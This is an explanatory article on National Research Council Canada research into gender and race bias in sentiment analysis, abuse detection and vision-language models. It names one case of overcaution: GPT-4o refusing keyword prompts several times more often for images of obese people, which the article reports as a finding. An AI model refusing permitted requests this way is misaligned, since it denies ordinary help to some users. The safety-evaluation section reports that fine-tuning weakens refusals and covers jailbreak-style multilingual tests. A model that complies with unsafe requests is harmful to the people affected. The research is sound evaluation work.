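# National Research Council Canada research on social bias and abusive language in NLP systems

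## The researchers, their questions and the basic terms

The National Research Council Canada (NRC) is the Canadian federal government's research organisation. In 2021–22 it had more than 4,000 staff and 14 research centres, according to its annual report, *Research powered by people*. One centre, Digital Technologies, works on natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. Since 2018 a small group of NRC researchers has asked whether such systems, and systems that handle images, treat people differently because of gender, race or membership of some other group. The group has also asked why programs designed to detect abusive posts miss so much abuse while flagging harmless text. Most of the systems it tested date from 2018 to 2023, so the scores do not describe the models people use now, but the testing methods are much less dated.

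Three people wrote most of this work. Svetlana Kiritchenko joined the NRC after finishing a doctorate at the University of Ottawa in 2005, according to CAIAC's *Expert profile*, and at first worked on biological data and medical text. Isar Nejadgholi led AI research at a private company, IMRSV Data Labs, before joining the NRC, according to Nejadgholi's personal page. Kathleen Fraser completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2016 and also studies signs of cognitive decline in speech.

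Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad wrote the earliest of the bias studies, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). Mohammad had helped organise the competition that supplied the systems. Fraser and Kiritchenko made PAIRS, a set of matched images for testing systems that describe pictures. Fraser led the studies of stereotypes in human writing, and Nejadgholi led the tests of abuse classifiers on new kinds of data. Esma Balkır was first author of the papers on explaining a classifier's decisions, with Kiritchenko, Fraser and Nejadgholi as co-authors.

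### Basic terms

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of feeling in a text. A system reads "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", a test sentence from the 2018 study, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how sad, angry or joyful the writer seems.

A classifier sorts texts into categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled. After training on thousands of comments marked abusive or harmless, it can label a new comment as one or the other. It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it labels abusive, and a false negative is an abusive text that it labels harmless.

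Both kinds of system need words represented as numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, arranged so that similar meanings are close together. For example, "glad" is much closer to "happy" than to "bicycle". Developers usually derive embeddings from huge amounts of human writing, such as Wikipedia, news stories or tweets, so the embeddings reflect the writers' habits as well as the meanings of words. If people write "he" near "programmer" more often than "she", the numbers will reflect that. Kiritchenko and Mohammad name embeddings, training data and word lists among the usual sources of bias in NLP systems.

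A stereotype is a widely held belief about the traits of a social group, applied to its members as individuals, for instance that men make better programmers. Social bias, as these researchers study it, is a systematic difference in a program's output tied to a person's group where the group should not matter. A program that ranks men's applications for a programming job above equally good ones from women has a social bias, and the stereotype probably explains it. Bias can also arise without a stereotype, since a program may handle a name badly simply because the name was rare in its training data. The difference has to be systematic because one odd score on one sentence proves very little.

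People disagree about what counts as abuse. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, use the word for any language that could offend, demean or marginalise another person. Explicit abuse contains slurs, obscenities or open threats. Implicit abuse depends on sarcasm, context or a stereotype the reader is expected to know. One post they reproduce, which their table lists as racist and insulting, complains of "importing millions" of migrants without using a rude word. Researchers often collect examples by searching social media for known abusive words. This finds plenty of explicit abuse but very little implicit abuse, so classifiers have few implicit examples to learn from.

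A text isn't necessarily abusive because it contains a rude word or an identity term, which is a word that names a social group, such as "women" or "Muslims". People can swear about a bad film without attacking anyone. Identity terms appear in hate speech, but also in news reports and in people's accounts of their own lives, and harsh criticism of a religion can share most of its vocabulary with an attack on believers.

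### Two kinds of unfairness

Kiritchenko and colleagues aimed for systems that perform equally well on texts "about or written by" different groups. Texts about a group and texts written by its members pose two separate problems.

The first case is texts about a group, where a system's output changes with the person or group mentioned, whoever wrote the text. For example, a system may score "My daughter feels devastated" higher for sadness than "My son feels devastated", and repeat this across hundreds of similar pairs. An abuse classifier may also produce more false positives for texts that mention certain groups, as Lucas Dixon and colleagues found in 2018.

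Classifiers can also be biased against posts written by members of a group, even when the posts don't mention race. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers made more false positive errors on posts with features of African American English. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a press report from the same year that some leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times more likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive.

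The two problems need different tests. For texts about a group, a researcher can change one word in a sentence and compare the scores. The two scores should match, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct score. For texts written by a group, there is no single word to swap, so the researcher needs real writing, some knowledge of who wrote it, and a trustworthy label for each text. Trustworthy labels are hard to get. If the people who labelled the data did not know the dialect and mistook ordinary phrases for insults, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will look accurate when the researcher checks it against their labels.

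The 2018 study tests only how systems score texts about people. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say they did not examine accuracy on text written by people of different races or genders, and they built their sentences from their own templates. A system could pass their test by giving both sentences in every pair the same score and still misinterpret the way a particular community writes.

### Why bias and abuse detection belong together

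A moderation system can fail people who belong to minorities by leaving up abuse aimed at them or by taking down their own harmless posts. The same people are often the most exposed to both failures. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that victims of online abuse often belong to ethnic minorities or the LGBTQ community or have disabilities, and they cite Black activists who reported that Facebook had deleted their posts about experiences of racism.

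A single weakness can make a classifier both miss abuse and remove harmless posts. A classifier that relies heavily on individual words misses a politely phrased stereotype, because the post contains none of the words it has learned to associate with abuse. It also removes a Muslim user's account of being harassed, because that post contains several of them. Changing the score at which the platform removes posts will not help much, because a lower threshold catches more abuse but deletes more harmless posts, and a higher one does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, developers have to change what the classifier has learned, so they need to study its bias by finding out which words and which groups it gets wrong.

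The survey, published in a journal in 2021, puts this in terms of rights. It draws on a Harvard study of 36 documents on AI ethics, which found eight recurring principles, including privacy, fairness, accountability and human control of technology. The central conflict is between freedom of speech and respect for equality and dignity. A false positive threatens freedom of speech, while a false negative threatens equality and dignity. Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that the conflict is smaller than it looks because threats and insults also silence people, some of whom will leave a forum that protects every insult. This is a good answer to the view that any moderation is an attack on free speech, but it helps less with a borderline post, where somebody still has to decide whether the poster or the people targeted would lose more.

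They also doubt that a classifier should make that decision alone. Many published systems of the time were around 80 per cent accurate, or wrong about one time in five, and some of the decisions counted as correct were open to dispute. They therefore insist that users should be able to appeal to a human and learn why a post was removed.

Their main recommendations start with the task itself. Sorting posts into abusive and not abusive, then deleting one pile, is in their view too crude, and they would have researchers record the target of the abuse, its severity and whether it is explicit or implicit. Platforms could then respond in milder ways than deletion:

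- A platform can quarantine a suspect post, warning the sender and the recipients and letting each recipient decide whether to read it.
- It can design its tools so that hostile behaviour takes extra effort. When the game *League of Legends* made players opt in to chat with the opposing team, negative conversations fell and positive ones rose.
- People can answer abuse with counterspeech, a calm reply that takes apart the stereotype or false claim, and software can help them to write it.

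Three further recommendations are that researchers build tools that reveal what a classifier relies on, draw on psychology and the social sciences, and involve the communities that suffer abuse, starting with the decision whether to build a system.

Quarantine is probably the most practical of these ideas, and it shows how much the whole programme still depends on good classifiers. A false positive harms the author less when the post carries a warning than when it is removed. But if the classifier flags one dialect more than others, its speakers will repeatedly see warnings on their ordinary conversation. The survey reviews other people's research and contains no experiment on this point. It also cautioned that the language technology of 2020 could not reliably explain a decision in plain words. Current models write fluent explanations on request, but these may not give the actual reasons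 for the classifier's decision.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the turn to safety testing

In November 2024 the federal government set up the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), with $50 million over five years, to study the risks of advanced AI systems. The innovation department leads it. At the launch, the Government of Canada announced two research streams. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds projects that outside experts propose, and the NRC carries out projects that the government directs. By late 2025 the government-directed stream had started 13 projects, on subjects from deepfake detection to autonomous agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The CIFAR stream had begun a project on dialect bias, which is unfair treatment of a group's writing.

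The arrangement was still in place in July 2026, when the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute said it drew on the NRC's research capabilities. That year the NRC was also recruiting for a new AI Safety Lab to run large-scale evaluations of the most advanced models, according to its job posting *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)*.

Fraser, a member of the bias group, was in the NRC delegation at the first meeting of the international network of such institutes in 2024 and worked on a joint testing exercise that the network presented at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, according to Carleton University's *Kathleen Fraser*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the multilingual tests, lists Nejadgholi, also of the bias group, among the contributors.

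In those tests, the institutes gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results generally within 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. These figures are only indicative, because the tests covered two models, ran once per language and had few human reviewers. A third language model graded the answers, and the more useful finding is that people who checked its grades found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported this in February 2025. Canada had contributed to the work in Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese.

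The group's own papers have moved the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on a particular set of examples. Even harmless examples can weaken the model's refusal of dangerous requests. To find out how consistently this damage can be measured, the researchers repeated the training with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of the process. In the most extreme case, one copy of a small Llama model complied with 73 per cent of 440 unsafe requests and another with 82 per cent. A researcher who trained only one copy before a safety fix and one after it could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of the fix.

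A year later, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi returned to the subject with two NRC colleagues in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice school science questions. Some models overfitted to the format and answered every prompt with a single letter, even requests for dangerous help. These replies were harmless, but Llama Guard, a classifier that many researchers use to judge safety, marked many of them as unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data. The setting is new for the group, but the error is a false positive on unfamiliar text, similar to those it had studied in abuse detection.

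Fraser has since left the NRC and is now an associate professor at the University of Ottawa. Fraser's listed current projects include AI safety evaluation and stereotyping.

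## Matched sentences: gender and race bias in sentiment analysis

The group's first study of bias examined systems that score the emotion in tweets. Real tweets are of little use for testing these systems for gender or race bias, because a tweet about a woman and a tweet about a man usually differ in many other ways. So Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote their own sentences, which they called the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC).

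### Building the corpus

The corpus starts from eleven templates, which are sentences with gaps. Seven have gaps for a person and an emotion word, for example "The situation makes *person* feel *emotion*". The other four, such as "I saw *person* in the market", have a gap only for the person and express no emotion.

Sixty different words, phrases and names can fill the person gap. Twenty are words or phrases in pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my sister" and "my brother". The other forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. Kiritchenko and Mohammad took these names from a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues. The African American names include Latisha and Darnell, and the European American names include Amanda and Harry.

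Each emotional template takes 20 emotion words from *Roget's Thesaurus*, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. There are two such lists, one for how a person feels (such as "miserable") and one for describing things like a conversation (such as "heartbreaking"). Combining the seven emotional templates with 60 people and 20 words gives 8,400 sentences. The four neutral templates add 240, for a total of 8,640.

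Kiritchenko and Mohammad compare a system's scores on pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". They subtract the male score from the female one, so if a system gives the first sentence a sadness score of 0.72 and the second 0.70, the difference is +0.02. They then check whether the system tends to score one gender higher across all the pairs.

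First names such as Amanda and Alonzo have no natural counterparts, so the researchers compare the average score over the 20 female names with the average over the 20 male names in the same sentence. The sentence about a heartbreaking conversation therefore gives eleven gender comparisons, ten from the paired phrases and one from the names. There are 144 combinations of template and emotion word, counting the four neutral sentences, so each system faces 1,584 gender comparisons. Race is tested only through names, by comparing the average score for African American names with the average for European American names, which gives 144 comparisons.

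### A hidden test in a contest

The systems came from SemEval-2018 Task 1, "Affect in Tweets", a contest in which teams used tweets that people had scored for emotional intensity to build systems that predicted the scores of new ones. The bias study used five of its English tasks: anger, fear, joy, sadness and valence (how positive or negative the writer's state of mind is). Fifty teams made 219 submissions to these tasks.

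Every team also received a second test file "of unknown origin", the EEC, with instructions to run the same final system on it. The contest rules allowed the organisers to analyse the predictions in any way they liked. The teams learned the file's purpose only afterwards, so they could not adjust their systems to pass. Nobody can repeat this blind test with the same sentences, because they have been public since 2018.

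For each submission Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a paired t-test on gender and another on race. The test computes

t = average difference ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they scatter, and n is the number of pairs. A large t means that chance would rarely produce so steady a lean in a system that had none. Researchers usually accept a result when that probability is below 0.05. But 219 submissions, each tested twice, make 438 tests, and at that threshold about 22 of them would show a bias by luck alone even if every system were fair. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore divided 0.05 by 438, which is called a Bonferroni correction, and counted a difference as significant only if the probability was below roughly 0.0001.

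Because n is large, even very small average differences can pass this strict threshold. With 1,584 pairs, the average difference has to be only about a tenth of s, so if s is 0.02, an average of 0.002 is enough. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is not quite true. If a system scores "my boyfriend" oddly, it can do so in 144 sentences. A significant result is therefore good evidence that a system tends to score one gender higher on these sentences, but weaker evidence that it does so with other words for men and women.

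### Results

The table gives the number of submissions in each group. "None" means no significant difference, and the other columns show which sentences received the higher scores.

| Task | Submissions | Gender: none | Women higher | Men higher | Race: none | African American names higher | European American names higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
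| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence (sentiment) | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Of the 219 submissions, 167 showed significant differences in scores by gender and 186 by race. For sentiment, only 5 of the 36 submissions showed no gender difference, and only 3 showed no race difference.

The race results are also much more uniform in direction than the gender results. Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and those with European American names higher scores for joy and positive sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this with a stereotype that associates African Americans with negative emotions, and the pattern fits on all five tasks. They also read the gender results as reflecting the belief that women are more emotional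 and that situations involving men are more frightening. The evidence for that reading is weaker, because the systems split almost evenly on which gender they scored higher for sadness.

The gender differences were small. In submissions that scored one gender significantly higher, they averaged 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest difference for any single pair was 0.34. The race differences were even smaller, partly because averaging over 20 names reduces the extremes.

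A submission with no significant gender difference was not necessarily fairer. On anger, twelve submissions showed no significant difference, but they scored the woman's sentence higher by an average of 0.042 in some pairs and lower by an average of 0.043 in others. In the submissions with a significant difference, the corresponding averages were between 0.010 and 0.019. The twelve submissions made larger errors, but these cancelled out. The same happened on fear, joy and sadness, though not clearly on sentiment. Most of the submissions with no significant difference also predicted real tweets badly, so ranking systems by the significance test alone would favor some of the worst ones.

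Gender words seem to affect scores more when a sentence contains little else. The average differences between genders tended to be larger on the four neutral templates than on the whole corpus. Only 29 submissions scored one gender significantly higher on these templates, but the test was far less sensitive because it used 44 comparisons instead of 1,584.

### Where the bias came from, and whether it matters

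Kiritchenko and Mohammad included a simple baseline, a support vector machine (an older learning method) that used only the individual words in the contest's training tweets. It also scored the groups slightly differently, so the tweets contained some bias. But its race differences went in the opposite direction from those of most systems on every task except joy. It gave European American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and African American names more positive sentiment scores. Its race differences were also tiny, varying by less than 0.002.

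The training tweets alone therefore do not explain the pattern in the other systems. Many teams had added embeddings or emotion word lists that came from other text, and these are likely causes. The study did not have enough information about what each team used to identify which of them was responsible.

The study also did not measure harm. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that the effect of a difference under 3 per cent depends on the application and needs further study. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) equate a 3 per cent gap on a five-point scale with taking one point off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group, or changing three of them from the best score to the worst. A company that reads only its average rating might never notice. The risk is greater where a system ranks individuals, as in Kiritchenko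 and Mohammad's example of customer support software that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. Even there, a gap of 0.02 changes the order only of calls with nearly equal scores.

### Does the wording decide the result?

Few people would tweet an EEC sentence such as "The situation makes Shaniqua feel irritated", although it is grammatical. The survey *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) called the EEC a good step but suggested that its templates "might be too simplistic". The results may also depend on how the templates are worded, which would be a more serious problem.

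Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the contest's sentiment data and made 40 rewordings of seven EEC templates, such as "*Person* is feeling *emotion* due to the situation". The gender result changed in 13 of the 40 cases. A significant lean towards men disappeared in nine, appeared in three where the original template had shown none, and reversed in one.

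That is a good reason not to trust a result from one template. It matters less for the EEC's overall results, which pool eleven templates, and a single reversal in 40 suggests that wording mostly determined whether a difference was large enough to pass the test. Seshadri and colleagues had no access to the 219 submissions, so it is unknown how many would have changed category. Tests with only one template are much more vulnerable to changes in wording. In a fill-in-the-blank test of character traits, changing "is" to "was" raised from 22 to 67 per cent the share of positive traits that the model associated more with men. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reached conclusions consistent with these using a wider set of models.

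One remedy is to use sentences that people actually wrote. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) recommended this in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* after finding that tests of gender and occupation were very sensitive to template design. To test sentiment analysis, Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, took real film reviews and made two versions of each, one with every gendered word in its male form and the other with every one in its female form. They compared the scores that 63 classifiers gave the two versions. The classifiers were built on seven models pretrained on a large body of general text.

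Of the 63 classifiers, 57 showed a significant difference, and the differences were again tiny, mostly below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jentzsch and Turan warn that the large number of reviews probably helped make these differences significant. The EEC's main gender finding therefore does not depend on artificial sentences, though the direction of the bias may depend on them. Of the 57 biased classifiers, 41 favoured the male version and 16 the female, whereas most of the contest systems had scored women's sentences as more positive.

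Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 2018 study changed only one word or phrase at a time, and they suggested that sentences with several gendered words might show a bigger effect. In the classifiers that Jentzsch and Turan trained on unaltered film reviews, swapping 341 pairs of gendered words produced roughly twice the difference that swapping pronouns alone did. The 2018 study also left open where the bias came from. In Jentzsch and Turan's experiments, removing or balancing the gendered words in the training reviews had little effect on the bias, while the choice of pretrained model had a large one. This fits the suspicion that much of the bias came from outside resources.

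### What a name signals

The race results have a weakness that most of the gender comparisons don't. A phrase like "my aunt" makes gender clear, but the EEC indicates race only through first names, which also convey other information.

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents associated Black names with less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than white names. Tanisha and Lakisha, both in the EEC, were among the few names that differed significantly from the average Black name, Tanisha in perceived education and Lakisha in perceived income. The class gap remained when the researchers stated the person's education, though a degree from an elite university made it much smaller.

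Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020) found in *What Age Is in a Name?* that people assumed the Black-sounding names in a well-known job-application experiment belonged to younger people than the white-sounding names did.

Choosing different names does not easily solve the problem. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are. However, Crabtree and colleagues cite Butler and Homola's *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* as support for the view that class signals do not drive people's responses in such experiments.

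All of that research concerns human readers. A language model's treatment of a name depends on how often the name occurred and in what text. Models break rarer words into pieces, and white men's names are more likely than others to stay whole. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), whose two title names are both in the EEC, tested whether this explains the apparent racial bias. It gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, using 686 names. BERT still treated Black and white women's names differently when the number of pieces was the same. The number of pieces also made a difference among names of the same race and gender. Rarity therefore explains part of the apparent bias, and race, or something closely tied to it such as class, explains another part. The results were weaker for two other models.

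Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over 20 names, which evens out the oddities of single names but cannot remove a class or age difference that runs through the whole list. Their result therefore shows only that most systems scored distinctively African American names differently. Race is the most likely reason, but the test cannot separate it from everything else the names suggest. PAIRS, the group's later set of matched pictures, avoids this difficulty because images show the person directly.

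Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object more broadly to using names as evidence of race or gender. Associations vary between countries and over time, and a list of male and female names leaves out non-binary people. Some of their strongest evidence is about software that predicts a real person's race from a name, which misclassifies people who identify as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 per cent of the time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad were not predicting anyone's identity, and Gautam and colleagues accept that some names may work better as a measure of how others perceive a person, but the objection to the categories still holds. Kiritchenko and Mohammad said that their corpus was not comprehensive and planned to add more races, genders, countries and professions.

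### Later uses

The EEC's American names and English grammar also tie it to one country. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to rebuild the templates in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They could not translate the templates directly because, in German for example, articles and nouns change with gender and case. For race and immigration, they mostly dropped names. One German pair compares "the Turkish man" with "him". This makes the group explicit, but the match is looser because the first phrase contains information that the second lacks.

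Their systems, trained on Amazon reviews, were generally more biased in these languages than in English. Pretrained models were less biased overall than simple baselines without pretraining. The baselines made drastic errors, and the German one sometimes switched from very positive to very negative when the group changed, while the pretrained models made many smaller shifts. This is consistent with the evidence that bias comes from pretrained models, because pretraining can reduce total bias and still be the source of much of what remains. In the cross-lingual study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the same sentences to test the common shortcut of training a multilingual model on English reviews and applying it directly to another language, which usually increased bias.

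Other researchers kept the matched pairs but replaced the handwritten sentences. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that turns real reviews into templates. The program finds every reference to a person, so that when Jake becomes Julia, "his" becomes "her" throughout. It can also vary occupation and country of origin. In ten sentiment models, it found more cases of biased scoring than the EEC did. That count partly depends on how many sentences the program can generate, so it is better evidence of wider coverage than of greater bias. *BiasTestGPT* (2023) used ChatGPT to write the test sentences, and gives examples in which they give different results from handwritten templates.

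*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) used the EEC for a preliminary test of BERT, then introduced new English and German templates about professions and retrained the model on other text to reduce its gender bias.

A 2025 survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, still describes the EEC as a frequent choice for checking whether classifiers score near-identical sentences differently. Researchers now try to vary the wording systematically. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate and paraphrase test templates in six languages, partly because a small set of prompts may give an unreliable result. This makes it easy to produce variations, but a faulty paraphrase can spoil a test, and one of the paper's examples is the ungrammatical "Is a men better than a women?"

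A newer paper, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026), also casts doubt on scoring the two sentences of a pair separately. In its example, a school needs a mathematics teacher. Researchers can ask a model whether the school should hire Mary and, in a separate prompt, whether it should hire James, or they can make the model choose between the two. The team ran both versions of several bias tests on recent models. In one test, built from stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences about gender, the ten main models showed a gap of 0.02 to 0.16 when they judged each sentence alone and 0.51 to 0.82 when they had to choose, where 0 is equal treatment and 1 is a complete preference. Results did not differ significantly between the two versions when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question.

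Models score each EEC sentence separately, so a current model could pass the test and still favour one gender when it has to choose. The larger figures from forced-choice tests need careful reading, because a model that only slightly prefers James may name him every time. Those results are relevant to an employer who asks a model to pick one person from a shortlist, but separate scoring is the closer test for a system that scores one tweet at a time, as the contest entries did.

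## Matched images and human-written descriptions: how stereotypes appear

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) extended the idea of matched pairs from sentences to images. They tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Their test set, PAIRS, has 200 AI-generated images of 50 scenes. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

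### Making and scoring the images

The researchers made the pictures in 2023 with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They started with a prompt such as "a photo portrait of a person cooking dinner". Once they had a usable picture, they ran Midjourney's variation command with a changed description, such as a Black woman cooking dinner, and repeated this until they had all four people in nearly the same kitchen. They then checked every set by eye. Small differences in the background remained, and a model might react to them.

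An earlier pilot study by the group, *Diversity Is Not a One-Way Street* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023), examined racial bias in image generators and ethical interventions meant to reduce it. PAIRS uses an image generator only as a tool, but how the generator depicts people still matters, because its picture of "a Black man" may rely on stereotyped features.

Twenty of the scenes show people at work in settings that suit two jobs, one done mostly by men in the United States and one mostly by women. Another twenty show everyday activities such as cooking or riding a bus. The last ten could be innocent or criminal. For example, a person in a ski mask may be a skier or a robber, and a person opening a window may be the homeowner or a burglar. Black Americans' accounts of being mistaken for criminals during ordinary activities inspired these ten.

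Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four research models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. For each image of an occupation scene, they asked three times which of the two jobs the person had. They scored an answer as 1 if it named the male-dominated job, −1 if it named the female-dominated job, and 0 if it was a refusal or anything else.

The person in hospital scrubs, for example, may be a doctor or a nurse. If a model calls the man a doctor all three times, his average score is 1. If it calls the woman a nurse twice and declines to choose once, her average is −0.67, so the gap is 1.67 out of a possible 2. A model that declined every time would score 0 for both people, and one that treated some detail of the room as a sign of a doctor would score 1 for both. Fraser and Kiritchenko accept either pattern as unbiased, since the picture doesn't show which job the person has and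 only the gap between the groups matters.

### Answers to direct questions

All four models linked the male-dominated jobs with men significantly more than with women. Every model tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. The models also tended strongly to label a man in a headset a system administrator and a woman in a headset a receptionist.

For the everyday scenes, Fraser and Kiritchenko asked five questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor, or the boss or an employee. Three of the four models gave white people higher status, but the difference was significant only for mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP. All four models were more likely to place white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, but the differences on the questions about education and bosses were small and mixed.

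No model showed a significant difference by race on the possibly criminal scenes. However, each model gave only 60 answers per race, covering about ten scenes, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Stories about the same pictures

Fraser and Kiritchenko then gave the models the same ten scenes with open-ended requests, such as to write a story about the image or to describe themselves as the person in it. They compared the results using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word appears with one group than it would if the word and group were unrelated.

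The researchers found clear bias against Black men or Black women in the models' responses to three of the ten scenes. In one, which shows a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with words such as "prisoner" or "inmate". Three did the same for the white man and two for the Black woman, but none did for the white woman, whom mPLUG-Owl described as feeling "like a hard worker and professional". In a courtroom scene, some models linked Black people with crime, but none linked white people with it. In the third scene, mPLUG-Owl described a Black man near a window as a criminal.

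The differences were not all in the same direction, as miniGPT-4 treated only the white man in the ski mask as suspicious. The word comparison is also more qualitative than the scoring of direct answers, and comparing thousands of words will turn up some differences by chance. Even so, a developer who relied on the direct questions would have judged all four models acceptable on race and crime. Direct questions give the model a harmless answer to choose, but to write a story it has to invent a past and a motive, which it can draw from a stereotype.

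Other differences were subtler. The models often described Black subjects as "Black" or "African-American" but did not label white subjects by race. LLaVA wrote that the Black male runner grew up in a low-income neighbourhood and that the white female runner attended a top private school.

Such stories made Fraser and Kiritchenko doubt that race should always make no difference, which was the standard they had set for the direct questions. They ask whether anyone really wants stories so neutral that a reader could not match them to one of the four pictures. Critics of racial colour-blindness argue that ignoring race also hides discrimination, so a story might reasonably mention what a Black character has faced. But invented hardship for an invented person has less value than a real person's account, and it may spread the stereotype further. They conclude that the answer depends on how people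 use the model. Judging many stories together partly solves the problem, because one Black runner with a poor childhood is an ordinary character, but a model that gives that childhood to most Black runners and few white ones is stereotyping.

### Larger sets of images

Fraser and Kiritchenko joined researchers at Intel Labs for a much larger test, reported in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). The test used 171,000 generated images of people in various occupations. The images in each matched set differed in two features, chosen from race, gender and a physical characteristic (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). Five open models produced more than 57 million responses, some to prompts from the PAIRS study.

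Nobody could read that much text, so the researchers scored it with Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. For each matched set they calculated

MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

The average gaps were mostly small. When asked for five keywords about the person, the five open models had average gaps of 0.10 to 0.20 on images varying race and gender. Some gap is inevitable even without bias because a model's wording varies from run to run, and larger sets produce larger gaps by chance.

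In the sets with the widest gaps in toxicity scores, images of Black people produced the highest-scoring text 40 to 50 per cent of the time, though they made up only two of the twelve images in a set. Images of obese people did so 60 to 80 per cent of the time in sets where they were two of ten. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be biased in scoring text about particular groups, although human raters substantially agreed with its scores.

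Direct questions again revealed less than free text. When the researchers asked for numerical ratings of job performance and similar qualities, they mostly found no meaningful differences, except that obese people received lower ratings.

The PAIRS study had left open whether such bias comes from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joins them. Howard and colleagues therefore replaced each picture with a short description and gave it to the language model alone. The toxicity gaps with pictures and with descriptions were correlated, from 0.50 to 0.77 depending on the model, which suggests that much of the bias was already in the language model. Most of the combined models had wider gaps than the language model alone, so adding vision probably made the bias worse. Instructions not to judge people by appearance narrowed the gaps in some models, but on the keyword prompt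 all five instructions widened them in the smallest model.

GPT-4o, the one commercial model in the study, had narrower gaps than the open models. But it refused to answer the keyword prompt for 4 to 6 per cent of images of obese people, about five times its rate for other body types and ages. Those refusals kept offensive text out of the results but made the service less useful for obese people.

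In addition to artificial images, Howard and colleagues tested 4,934 real photographs, and all five open models again produced the most toxic text about Black people. The photographs were not matched, so other differences between them may have contributed to this result.

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same, because race shapes experience and opportunity. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they are changing an image, which has no life history. This is a good answer when testing how a model reacts to appearance, but it would not justify using the same method to estimate discrimination against real people.

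Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a larger test of occupational gender bias, *GenderBias-VL*, with 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations. They criticise PAIRS as too small and not rigorous enough, but incorrectly describe it as having 40 images of ten scenes. It has 200 images of 50 scenes. They found widespread gender bias in 15 open models and in GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, and reported that more capable models tended to be more biased.

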